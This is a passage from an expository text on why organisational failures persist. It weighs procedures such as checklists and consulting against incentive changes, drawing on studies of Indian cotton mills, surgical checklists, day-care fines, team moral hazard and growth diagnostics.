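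Their most contentious claim is that companies which gain from the present rules promote the idea that individuals are responsible, while lobbying to keep the rules as they are. In the early 2000s, BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint" and offered an online calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Next Big Idea Club's *The Clever Corporate Sleight of Hand That Keeps Individuals Guilty* adds that packaging and drinks companies sponsored a famous American campaign against litter.

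Chater and Loewenstein think that behavioural scientists, including themselves, helped these companies without meaning to, because psychologists are trained to look for the causes of problems in individual minds. They do not blame the greed of particular executives, who work under rules that virtually require them to promote their companies' interests.

### Does a small remedy displace a larger one?

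Until recently, there was little evidence for the claim that nudges reduce support for stronger policies. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, a post by the researchers who first tested the claim on a carbon tax, says the economist Richard Thaler pointed out this gap in 2017. Loewenstein then ran six experiments with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. They asked people to imagine being policymakers deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a nudge that would sign households up to renewable electricity unless they opted out, and they were free to choose both policies.

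In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% supported the carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer, compared with 55% when they could also choose the nudge. In two follow-up comparisons, support fell by about eight percentage points, but neither drop was statistically significant. In a larger experiment, support fell from 45% to 26%. Offering a nudge on retirement saving in that experiment made no difference to support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies at once.

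People with policy expertise showed the effect too. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, but only 59% did when asked about the nudge first. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

The last experiment suggests a remedy. When people considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax. When the researchers also told them how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, 72% supported the tax, and support for the nudge hardly changed. A manager who proposes training alongside a change to bonuses could likewise say roughly how much the training would achieve by itself.

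Critics have objected that these decisions were hypothetical. The sharpest reply came from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler. In *The real world of policymaking* (2023), he says he has worked on well over 2,000 regulations and knows of no case in which an individual-level policy stopped a systemic one. He thinks "nothing follows" from surveys when the question is how laws and regulations are actually made. If nudges do affect support for systemic policies, he finds it more plausible that they draw officials' attention to a problem and build support for stronger measures. He doubts that anyone could blame BP's interest in carbon footprints for the lack of a carbon tax in Britain or the United States, and calls the argument about companies a conspiracy theory.

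Sunstein's experience is good evidence that displacement does not often cause regulations to fail once officials are working on them. It is weaker evidence about proposals that nobody made because a milder policy seemed to be enough. Newell and Greenwell (2023) also consider the evidence for displacement limited. They add that chances to reform a system are rare, and that individual-level policies can help prepare for them.

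More recently, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) found no displacement in two experiments, reported in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. The first involved 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students, and the second about 625 members of the Australian public. Participants rated the effectiveness of different mixtures of individual and systemic policies. In the second experiment, some saw only individual policies, such as choosing a renewable electricity plan, while others saw only systemic ones or took a science quiz. Support for systemic policies was much the same whatever they had seen.

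Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate a list of policies and then say what else they supported, whereas Loewenstein and his colleagues asked people to decide whether to introduce a tax when they could also see a cheaper option. Displacement may therefore depend on whether people see the small remedy as a substitute for the large one. That would also explain why the retirement nudge had no effect and why information about the green nudge's limits restored support for the tax. The experiments were also run in different countries, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

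### Why researchers also choose individual remedies

In his commentary on Chater and Loewenstein, Thaler offers a simpler reason for the focus on individuals, which he calls "permission bias". Government behavioural teams can test only what they get approval to try, which is often the wording of a letter. They cannot try a carbon tax in half the country. Like the head of training who can add a course but not change a bonus, these teams may understand the system well but lack the authority to alter it.

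Thaler also disputes the idea that nudges leave systems unchanged. Britain required employers to enrol workers in a pension plan automatically but let workers opt out, and only about 8% did. The rule changed both what employers had to do and the choice workers faced, which shows how hard it can be to classify a policy as either a nudge or a system change.

Academic researchers face their own pressures. In *Structural problems require structural solutions*, Strohminger and Táíwò (2023) observe that senior scientists train juniors in their own methods, and that reviewers tend to favour work on topics they already study. A young researcher who starts studying institutions therefore takes a career risk. Strohminger and Táíwò expect behavioural scientists to keep running the studies that bring them promotion and funding, however persuasive Chater and Loewenstein's argument is.

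Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater (2025) have since published *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research*, which sets out an agenda for research on systems. Ghasemi and colleagues cite it to support the point that structural reform can make individual change easier to achieve and sustain.

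## When better procedures do work

A new procedure can fix a recurring failure when the people involved would gain by preventing it but don't know how. Some of the best evidence comes from cotton mills near Mumbai. The owners kept the profits, so they had good reason to run the mills well, but most ran them badly until consultants showed them what to change.

### Thirty-eight practices in Indian cotton mills

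*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) studied 17 family-owned cotton-weaving firms with about 270 employees on average. Waste and tools often blocked the factory floors. Yarn of different colours and types lay mixed together without labels, and some firms didn't know how much old yarn they had. Most plants recorded defects in their cloth, but few reviewed these records daily or had a standard way of acting on them.

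The researchers randomly chose 11 firms to receive full help and six for comparison. Consultants from an international firm spent a month at plants in both groups, assessing each plant and recommending changes. They then spent four months at 14 plants owned by the 11 firms, helping managers make the changes. Their list had 38 practices, most of them ordinary procedures such as servicing looms regularly, discussing defects every day and labelling yarn.

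The plants that received full help went from using 26% of these practices to 63%. The comparison plants, which received only the assessment and recommendations, increased their use by 12 percentage points, about a third as much as the plants that also received four months of practical help.

In their published 2013 article, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the changes raised productivity by 17% in the first year. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that output rose by 9.4% and annual profit by about $325,000 per plant. The researchers calculated the profit figure from the other improvements because the owners would not share their accounts. Estimates of the fall in defects range from about a third in the 2011 paper to roughly half in J-PAL's summary. The 2011 paper also estimated that yarn stocks fell by 16%, but not all of its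 statistical tests could rule out chance.

Defects fell because managers began to use what they recorded. A faulty loom that could previously have spoiled cloth for weeks now showed up in the daily count, and managers dealt with it at the next day's meeting.

Seventeen firms is a small sample, so Bloom and colleagues compared the result with what they would have found under each of the 12,376 ways of choosing 11 firms from 17. By this test, a change in defects as large as the one they observed had less than a 2% probability of arising by chance. The consultants' presence is unlikely to explain the change, since they also visited the comparison plants. But most of the 66 firms the researchers approached turned down the free help, often because the owners thought they didn't need it. The results may not apply to owners like these.

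### Why the owners had not made the changes before

Every two months, the consultants recorded why each plant had not adopted each missing practice. At the start, the firms had never heard of about 15% of the practices. They had heard of about another 45% but thought these would not be profitable. For example, owners who compared their cloth with that of other local mills concluded it was good enough, although it was poor by international standards. Many preferred to run a loom until it broke down rather than service it.

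To change the owners' minds, the consultants would service a few looms and show them the results. In Sialkot, by contrast, owners had relied on the word of cutters who stood to lose from the new die. Even once the mill owners were convinced, they had little time to make changes, because they already worked an average of 68 hours a week. Money was less of an obstacle, since the changes cost less than $3,000 per firm in the first year, excluding the consultants' fees, and many of these firms were already buying machines or opening factories.

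The evidence about the owners' reasons is weaker than the evidence that the practices worked. It relies on the consultants' interpretations of what owners and managers told them, and consultants make their living by supplying knowledge that firms lack. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative.

Incentives also contributed to the gains. The 38 practices included performance rewards for workers and managers, and J-PAL credits these with some of the improvement in efficiency and attendance. Daily records of stock and output also made it harder for a plant manager to steal without the owner noticing. Owners then trusted their managers with more decisions, and typically visited the factory three times a week instead of every day. So the experiment tested mostly process fixes, some of which also changed what managers could gain by cheating.

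### Which practices lasted

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back to the same firms in 2017 (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). The plants that had received full help were using 46% of the practices, down from 60% in 2011. In the comparison plants, use had fallen from 40% to 32%. Before returning, the researchers and consultants had predicted steeper declines.

Plants tended to keep the practices that had quickly improved quality or reduced stock. At least ten plants had started recording defects by type, clearing out old yarn and carrying out preventive maintenance, and none had stopped. Plants were more likely to give up displaying written instructions on the walls, updating efficiency charts and holding daily meetings about defects. At the plants that had received full help, well over half of the abandoned practices were dropped because a new plant manager had taken over. Another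 common reason was that directors had less time for the plant.

The owners had also copied practices to their other plants, which by 2017 were using about as many as the plants where the consultants had worked. Nobody was paying the owners to do this, so it is good evidence that they found the practices worthwhile. Few practices had spread from these firms to the others in the study.

The firms that had received full help were running about 50% more looms per worker than they would have without it. Bloom and colleagues had no direct measure of output in 2017, so they used the relationship between looms and output in a survey of 113 textile firms to infer that output per worker was about 35% higher.

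### Two studies of surgical checklists

Surgeons and nurses usually want their patients to survive, so operating theatres are another place where a procedure might help without any change in incentives. In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that they have given any antibiotics in time and that no sponges are missing.

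Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, and found that deaths fell by almost half. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison across nearly all the surgical hospitals in the province. The hospitals had adopted checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the health ministry prepared to make them publicly report checklist use. Deaths fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

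| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Introduction of the checklist | Local leader, training and visits from the researchers | Each hospital's own programme, with public reporting of use |

The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. If it caused all of the small drop in deaths there, it saved about 60 lives per 100,000 operations. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

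### Why the results differed

One explanation is that the earlier study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching their results. Hospitals are also more likely to publish a study of a checklist that seemed to work. The Ontario study had no comparison group either, but it covered almost every hospital, so it did not depend on which ones chose to publish. Urbach and colleagues add that surgery tends to become safer over time, which would have made the checklist look better than it was.

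Another explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thinks the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". After June 2010, the hospitals' combined reported use never fell below 98% of operations. Yet a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory completed it in full for only 39% of operations. Ontario's ministry published how often hospitals said they used the checklist, and a hospital could get a perfect score without doing the checks properly. Nearly all the hospitals scored highly, so the scores, like the team lead's signature, gave little information.

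At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the checklist but did not fall among the rest. Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of this gap reflects differences between the patients. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding heavily may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

Some of the Ontario evidence also suggests that box-ticking is not the whole explanation. If reluctant hospitals had treated the checklist as a formality, the more enthusiastic ones should have done better. Urbach and colleagues used early adoption as a sign of enthusiasm, but found no larger benefit among early adopters. Almost all the hospitals had also run training or some other special programme to introduce the checklist, though the province did not require team training.

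Ontario also started with a lower death rate, partly because about 60% of its operations were day cases. In the earlier study, deaths fell significantly only at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in rich countries they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. A low starting rate leaves fewer deaths to prevent, but it doesn't explain why the proportional fall in Ontario was so small. Among Ontario's emergency patients, more than 4% of whom died, deaths fell by about 9%, much the same as for patients overall. Complications fell by about 30% at the rich-country hospitals in the earlier study but hardly changed in Ontario, though the Ontario study relied on administrative records, which may have missed some.

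When the Ontario study appeared, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. A year later, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reported a trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance for the drop in deaths.

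In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped their teams adopt the checklist. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) found that deaths after inpatient surgery at these hospitals fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in three years. The state's other hospitals did not improve. Hospitals that volunteer for and finish such a programme may already be better at improving care, so this is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial. Still, both studies suggest that the checklist can make surgery safer when teams get help using it. According to a review of research in *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers*, the benefits may be larger in emergency surgery in poorer countries, which fits the pattern in the eight hospitals.

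### Deming's case against targets and ratings

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he estimated from his own experience that 94% of troubles come from the way an organisation sets up its work, which is management's responsibility, and 6% from special causes such as a particular worker or machine. He wanted managers to study and improve this system, and to abolish numerical quotas and annual merit ratings.

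Deming used a game with beads to show that defects can come from the process rather than the workers. Each worker dips a paddle with 50 holes into a box of beads, a fifth of which are red, and every red bead counts as a defect. Workers will draw ten red beads on average, but the best and worst of six workers will typically differ by about seven. A foreman who praises the best worker and scolds the worst is responding to luck. The only way to reduce the defects is to change what goes into the box, and only management can do that.

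Economists would agree that the foreman should not pay by results here, because the number of red beads is no evidence of what a worker did. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model also supports Deming's suspicion of quotas, as does Wells Fargo's experience with sales goals.

Deming went further than the economists because he objected to merit ratings in general. He thought they make people afraid, set colleagues against each other and destroy their pleasure in the work. For economists, the case for rewarding performance depends on how well the employer can measure it. Safelite, for example, could measure its installers' work well, and it would have lost the extra output from its piece rate, and perhaps some of its fastest installers, if it had followed Deming's proposals.

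Deming and the economists also hold different views of workers. Deming assumed that most people want to do good work and bad management gets in their way. Economists assume that what is good for the organisation may be bad for the person who has to do it, however conscientious she is. The two views can still lead to the same remedy, because a pay rule is part of the system that managers design. In Sialkot, neither Deming nor an economist would have expected more training to solve the problem. Deming would have opposed the cutters' piece rate on principle, while an economist would have wanted it adjusted for the slower die.

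The results from the mills near Mumbai support Deming's view that managers can prevent many defects by improving the system. But the consultants also recommended performance rewards, which he would have rejected, and the experiment cannot show how the mills would have done without the rewards.

### Rules as substitutes for rewards

Some rules, such as having to work in the office, encourage employees to work by removing other ways to spend their time. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that such rules are substitutes for performance incentives, and that employers should rely on them most where performance is hardest to assess.

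Their example compares a salesperson on commission with a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Suppose either could spend up to four hours of the working week on personal errands. The first hour of errands is worth 30 to the employee, the second 15, the third 5 and the fourth 2. An hour of work is worth 20 to the employer and is no burden to the employee.

The bureaucrat earns the same whatever he does, so he spends all four hours on errands. He gains 52 and his employer loses work worth 80. Banning errands would leave the two 28 better off in total, and the employer could compensate him by raising his wage by 52. The salesperson earns a commission of 10 for each hour she works, so she runs only the errands worth more than that.

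| | Hours of errands | Value of errands | Value of lost work | Combined gain from allowing errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucrat on a fixed wage | 4 | 52 | 80 | −28 |
| Salesperson on commission | 2 | 45 | 40 | +5 |

The employer should therefore ban errands for the bureaucrat but allow them for the salesperson. The ban also stops the bureaucrat from running the one errand worth more than an hour of his work. A higher commission, between 15 and 20, would lead the salesperson to run only that errand, but an employer who can't measure the bureaucrat's work can't pay him a commission on it.

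Holmström and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why some companies employ their own sales staff. An independent agent may sell several manufacturers' products and will favour the one that pays her best. A manufacturer that can measure her sales efforts accurately can compete for her attention with a higher commission. If part of her job is hard to measure, such as building customers' goodwill, the manufacturer may do better to hire her and forbid her to sell other companies' products. Holmström and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry in which companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff when parts of the work were hard to measure.

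A ban on selling competitors' products is a payoff fix, even if the staff handbook lists it as a procedure. It takes away the commission a salesperson could have earned elsewhere, so she gives up less by working for her employer. The ban works only if her employer can find out when she breaks it. The rule that mill workers must label yarn by colour and type is a process fix, because it helps people find the yarn they need without much changing what they gain from using it.

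## Why changing the payoffs can also fail

One of the main lessons Holmström draws from his work is that firms should usually avoid strong incentives. In his Nobel lecture, he says that powerful financial incentives inside firms "can be very dysfunctional" and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. An organisation whose managers understand the incentives may therefore still have good reasons to keep to procedures.

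### Bringing the market inside the firm

Holmström's plan to charge Ahlstrom's factories a market-like price for borrowing failed. He says he made all the usual beginner's mistakes, and he now thinks the idea itself was wrong. A market gives people strong rewards and lets them choose their work, while a firm can pay fixed salaries, assign the work and restrict what else people do. Holmström believes this combination is part of firms' advantage over markets, so a firm that copies the market's rewards gives up some of that advantage.

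Suppose head office judges a factory manager on profit after interest on his borrowing. He stops asking for money he doesn't need, as head office hoped. But he can also raise his profit by putting off replacing an old boiler, or by refusing to lend his engineers to another factory. Head office then has to reward maintenance and cooperation just as strongly, although it can't measure them nearly as well.

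Strong incentives can also lead to fraud. Holmström gives the example of public schools in Atlanta, where a 2001 US law had led to rewards based on test results. Investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Eleven teachers were later convicted of racketeering.

Sometimes an incentive fails only because it is badly designed. A saleswoman with a monthly target may hold back sales once she has reached it, or has no hope of reaching it, to get a head start on the next month. A flat commission on every sale would remove that temptation.

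Holmström's warning is about strong rewards, but some payoff fixes weaken an incentive instead. Wells Fargo did this when it dropped its sales goals, and excusing the team lead's delays would do the same.

### Two partners and one result

A firm that can't measure each person's work might reward the whole team for its joint result. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981, published as an article in 1982) shows that if only the joint result is visible, no way of dividing all of it among the members makes the efficient amount of effort each member's best choice. The efficient amount is the one that leaves the team as a whole best off, after subtracting the burden of the effort on its members.

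Suppose two consultants split their fees equally. Each unit of effort brings in 4, and e units cost the consultant who makes them ½e². Their combined gain is largest if each makes 4 units, since the next bit of effort would then cost as much as it earned. They would earn 32 in fees, and each would have 8 left from her share of 16 after subtracting 8 for her effort. But each consultant bears the full cost of her own effort and receives only 2 of every 4 it brings in, so she stops at 2 units.

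| Her effort | Her net if her partner makes 4 units | Her net if her partner makes 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 8 | 4 |
| 2 units | 10 | 6 |

Each partner gains 2 by slacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 instead of 8. Uneven shares don't help. If one partner keeps three-quarters of the fees, that partner makes 3 units of effort and the other makes 1, and their combined net falls from 12 to 11. In a firm of ten such partners with equal shares, each would make only a tenth of the efficient effort.

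Border (2004), in notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why no other formula for sharing the fees works. Nobody can tell who slacked, so when the fees fall, everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each of them. If one of the two consultants makes 3 units of effort instead of 4, the fees fall by 4 and she saves effort worth 3.5. To deter both, each one's pay would have to fall by at least 3.5, or 7 in total. But if they share out exactly what they earn, their combined pay can fall by only 4.

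The consultants can avoid this problem by agreeing not to split all the fees between themselves. For example, an outside owner could pay each of them 15 and keep the remaining 2 if fees reach 32, and pay them nothing if fees fall short. If one consultant puts in her 4 units of effort, the other nets 7 by putting in his and at best 0 by putting in less. Holmström concludes that firms whose owners do not do all the work themselves can have an advantage over partnerships.

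The scheme is fragile, though. If fees came to 31, the owner would keep all 31, so he could profit by bribing one of the consultants to slack. If each consultant expected the other to do nothing, neither would work, because reaching 32 alone would take effort costing 32. Bad luck could also leave both consultants unpaid even if they worked hard. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that schemes of this kind do not generally produce efficient effort when team members dislike risk. It also showed that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a poor result, can sometimes produce efficient effort while still sharing all the proceeds among the team, but many managers seem unlikely to propose one.

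A reliable record of who did what would help more than a new sharing formula, because the firm could then pay people for their own work. The firm may therefore have to fix its record-keeping process before it changes the payoffs.

### A buyer and a seller

Even with only two people and no hidden effort, every set of payoffs can fail because of private information. Suppose a firm lets its factories trade machines, and one factory has a press that another wants. The press could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to each factory, with every value equally likely, and each manager knows only his own factory's value. The firm wants the press to move whenever the buyer values it more.

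The two managers each name a price. If the buyer's is higher, he gets the press at the midpoint. The seller therefore has a reason to ask for more than the press is worth to him, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, describe the result when each chooses his best price given how the other sets his. They trade only if the buyer values the press at least 25 more than the seller does. A seller who values it at 40 asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48, so the press stays where it is, although moving it would have been worth 20 to the firm.

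Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules would do better on average in this example. They also proved more generally that no rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade. This holds for any buyer and seller whose possible values overlap, who each know only their own value, and who can each refuse to take part. For the press, the subsidy would have to average at least 16.7, equal to the average gain from trading it whenever the buyer values it more.

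The theorem rules out both a perfect negotiating procedure and a perfect pricing formula, but good ones are still possible. In this example, the best rules complete only 56% of the worthwhile trades, but the trades they miss are the least valuable, so they still achieve 84% of the possible gain.

The result also depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two people can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough. Garratt and Pycia also cite earlier work which found that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

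For a firm, the most important assumption may be that either side can refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that efficient rules can work without a subsidy if some people must take part even when they expect to lose. A head office, unlike a market, can order its managers to take part, although they can resign. This gives some support to Holmström's view that firms should use their authority instead of imitating markets.

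### The day-care fines

A new reward or penalty can also weaken the motives people already had. The best-known example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. A teacher had to stay with the children, but the contract specified no penalty. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

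| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, late arrivals doubled, and they stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them feel they were paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise another explanation, that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often. A centre might have refused to keep their child. In their account, the small fine convinced parents that the centre would do nothing worse, and they had no reason to change their minds when the fine ended.

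On either account, the fine changed more than one payoff. If guilt and worry had made lateness feel as bad as losing 15 shekels, and the fine removed both, then a fine of 10 shekels reduced the total penalty for lateness by the equivalent of 5 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have worked.

Ten centres are a small sample, and the result has not always held up. When other researchers described the same situation to people in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them late less often, and they gave their earlier answers again once the fine was removed from the scenario. But people may not predict their own behaviour well, so this is only modest evidence against the original finding.

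### What the reviews of incentives found

Reviews of the research suggest that displacement happens in some settings but is far from a general rule. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources made decisions about conserving them. Payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people on average conserved no less than they had before the payments began.

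*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) found that explicit incentives reduced voluntary cooperation in laboratory experiments where employers set wages and workers chose how much effort to make. This happened mostly because employers offered lower wages when they could also use explicit incentives. Workers responded to any given wage much as they did without incentives. An employer who added a bonus without cutting wages might therefore have lost much less voluntary cooperation.

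How well incentives work also depends on the kind of work. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a review of 40 years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while enjoyment of the work better predicted its quality. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding tasks like the team lead's review, where quality is what matters.

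Financial incentives may have very little effect on performance. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, gathered 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected for journals' and researchers' preference for striking results. After this correction, the average effect in field experiments was close to zero. In laboratory experiments the correlation was 0.07, so incentives explained only about 0.5% of the differences in performance that other factors left unexplained.

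That small average is hard to reconcile with the cameras in Rajasthan, which halved teachers' absence. The studies that Cala and colleagues reviewed ranged from school grades to blood donation and games, and payoffs may not have been the main obstacle in most of them. If so, changing payoffs could have a large effect where they were the obstacle and still have a small effect on average. But this is a guess, because they did not classify studies by what was holding people back, and they found little difference between types of task or sizes of reward. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a bonus will work.

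### Incentives and beliefs about good work

Henderson and Kaplan (2005) argue in *Inertia and Incentives* that firms struggle to change their incentives because incentives and beliefs about good work develop together. Managers learn over many years what a promising employee looks like, and employees learn what really gets them promoted. Senior managers often owe their own positions to these beliefs, so they may not notice when the beliefs go out of date. Standard theory can't explain this struggle because it assumes, unrealistically in their view, that everyone adjusts when a firm announces new incentives.

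In the late 1980s, the computer consultancy Andersen Consulting began hiring experienced strategy consultants from other firms. The new hires wanted the large individual bonuses they were used to. Andersen's existing consultants received no bonuses and trusted a system in which, as one partner put it, "everyone seems to get what they are due" over time. Nobody at the firm was sure what success in the new business would require, so nobody knew what to reward. Andersen tried several pay schemes close to its old one. These baffled the new consultants, and many of them left.

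Henderson and Kaplan see three difficulties in rewarding unfamiliar work. People may not know what they want from a new kind of job. Neither they nor their managers know which actions will work, or how to recognise them. And the firm has no record of rewarding such work, so its promises are hard to believe. Changing the rules may also look like breaking a promise to people who did well under the old ones.

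Their other main example is Kodak, which hired electronics specialists but tried to run digital photography like its very profitable film business. This shows the influence of old beliefs more clearly than that of old incentives. Henderson and Kaplan chose both cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not show how often it applies.

### Promises that nobody can write down

Many of the payoffs that matter most at work rest on relational contracts, which no court can enforce. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, point out that Toyota asks its production workers to solve problems but cannot list them in advance. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric pays bonuses that its staff regard as fair, though no manual could define a fair bonus for each worker in each year. Rival carmakers found Toyota difficult to copy even though they had hundreds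 of books about it.

Whether staff can expect a manager to keep such a promise depends on what she would gain by breaking it. Suppose she promises a bonus to staff who solve problems on their own initiative. If she pays it every year, she gains 10 a year. If she refuses to pay, she gains 30 that year, but her staff stop making the effort and she gains only 5 in each later year. Write C for her yearly gain from keeping the promise, D for her gain in the year she breaks it, P for her yearly gain afterwards, and r for the yearly rate at which she discounts the future. She does better by keeping it if

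r < (C − P) / (D − C) = (10 − 5) / (30 − 10) = 25%.

A manager who might soon leave has less reason to care about later years. Even if she is otherwise perfectly patient, a one-in-five chance of leaving each year has the same effect as a discount rate of 25%. In a firm where managers move on every two or three years, her staff would be right to doubt her. An unusually tempting year could also give them reason to doubt her, because D would be higher.

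To understand the promise, staff need to know what the manager wants, what would count as breaking the agreement and what would happen if someone broke it. Gibbons and Henderson think the hardest cases combine misunderstanding with mistrust. If a bonus is smaller than a worker expected, he can't tell whether he misread the promise or the manager cheated him.

The team lead faces this problem when the firm promises to excuse delays caused by reviews. If she has had the training, she gains 1 by reviewing if the firm keeps its promise and loses 6 if it counts the delay against her. So she will review only if she is more than 6/7 (about 86%) sure the firm will keep its promise. Seeing one colleague lose a bonus after a careful review might be enough to lower her confidence below that.

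### When a procedure is the best available choice

A process fix can be enough when the payoffs only slightly discourage the action. If a review cost the team lead 0.5 in bonus instead of 7, training alone would bring her net payoff to 2 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and she would do the review. The bonus rule would still discourage reviews, but the firm would have little reason to change it.

A process fix can also be the best choice when the payoffs are a serious obstacle but changing them is too risky. Suppose new bonus rules would gain a firm 60 if staff trusted them, but lose it 40 if staff didn't, because they would begin to doubt the firm's older promises too. With a 30% chance of trust, the expected result is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10. A checklist that prevents a few faults and is worth 5 is then the better option, though most of the faults will continue.

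The drawbacks of changing the payoffs count against doing so only if they harm the organisation. The head of operations who preferred a review procedure because new bonus rules would cause her trouble with colleagues made a choice that was sensible for her but bad for the firm.

A manager who adopts the checklist by mistake may use the same form and training as one who chose it for good reasons, but she expects it to stop the faults. When it doesn't, she is likely to blame careless staff and add a second checklist. The manager who had good reasons expected most of the faults to continue, and she can say which payoff she left unchanged and what would make it worth changing. In this example, she should switch to the new bonus rules once the chance that staff will trust them rises above 45%.

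## How to tell which constraint binds

People can blame bad incentives for almost any failure. Critics object that such explanations add nothing without evidence about the particular case, and that they imply the people involved put their own interests first. Explanations based on payoffs are especially open to the first objection, because payoffs include effort, blame and satisfaction as well as money. If a team lead could have reviewed a product and didn't, people can always say she was better off skipping it.

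An incentive explanation is testable when it names a payoff and predicts what would happen if that payoff changed. If a release bonus stops team leads from reviewing products, leads who don't receive it should review more often. If they don't, the explanation is probably wrong. The explanation doesn't have to imply that anyone is selfish, since a lead may skip a review because she hates to make her colleagues miss a deadline.

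The most useful observations are those that are more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose a manager thinks that lack of skill and the bonus are equally likely causes. She expects 30% of leads to pass a practical test of reviewing if lack of skill is the cause, and 90% if the bonus is. If a randomly chosen lead passes, the probability that the bonus is the cause rises from 50% to 75%, and if the lead fails, it falls to 12.5%. Another month of missing reviews would not help her decide, because she expects it under both explanations.

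### What growth diagnostics looks for

Economists who advise poor countries have a similar difficulty, since these countries usually have many problems at once. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) criticised giving governments long lists of reforms. Governments can carry out only some of them, and easing one problem can make another worse. For example, a help desk that pays staff for closed tickets might do more harm if it bought software that let them close tickets faster. The paper instead proposed working out what one would observe if a particular constraint were binding, and then checking for it.

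If a shortage of education were holding back growth, employers would compete for the few educated workers and pay them much more than other workers. If a shortage of savings were the constraint, borrowers would pay high interest rates. Around 2000, Brazil and El Salvador both had little schooling, low savings and slow growth despite major reforms, but they differed in how much more educated workers earned and in how much interest borrowers paid.

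| | Brazil | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling of the workforce | Among the lowest in Latin America | Among the lowest in Latin America |
| Extra earnings from education | About the highest in the region | Below the regional average |
| Interest rates on loans, among 16 countries | Highest | Lowest |
| Room to borrow abroad | Almost exhausted | Ample |

Brazil showed signs of a shortage of both schooling and savings. In El Salvador, banks had more money than local borrowers wanted and were lending to firms in neighbouring countries. When migrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that investors lacked profitable projects, so extra schooling or savings would probably have achieved little at the time.

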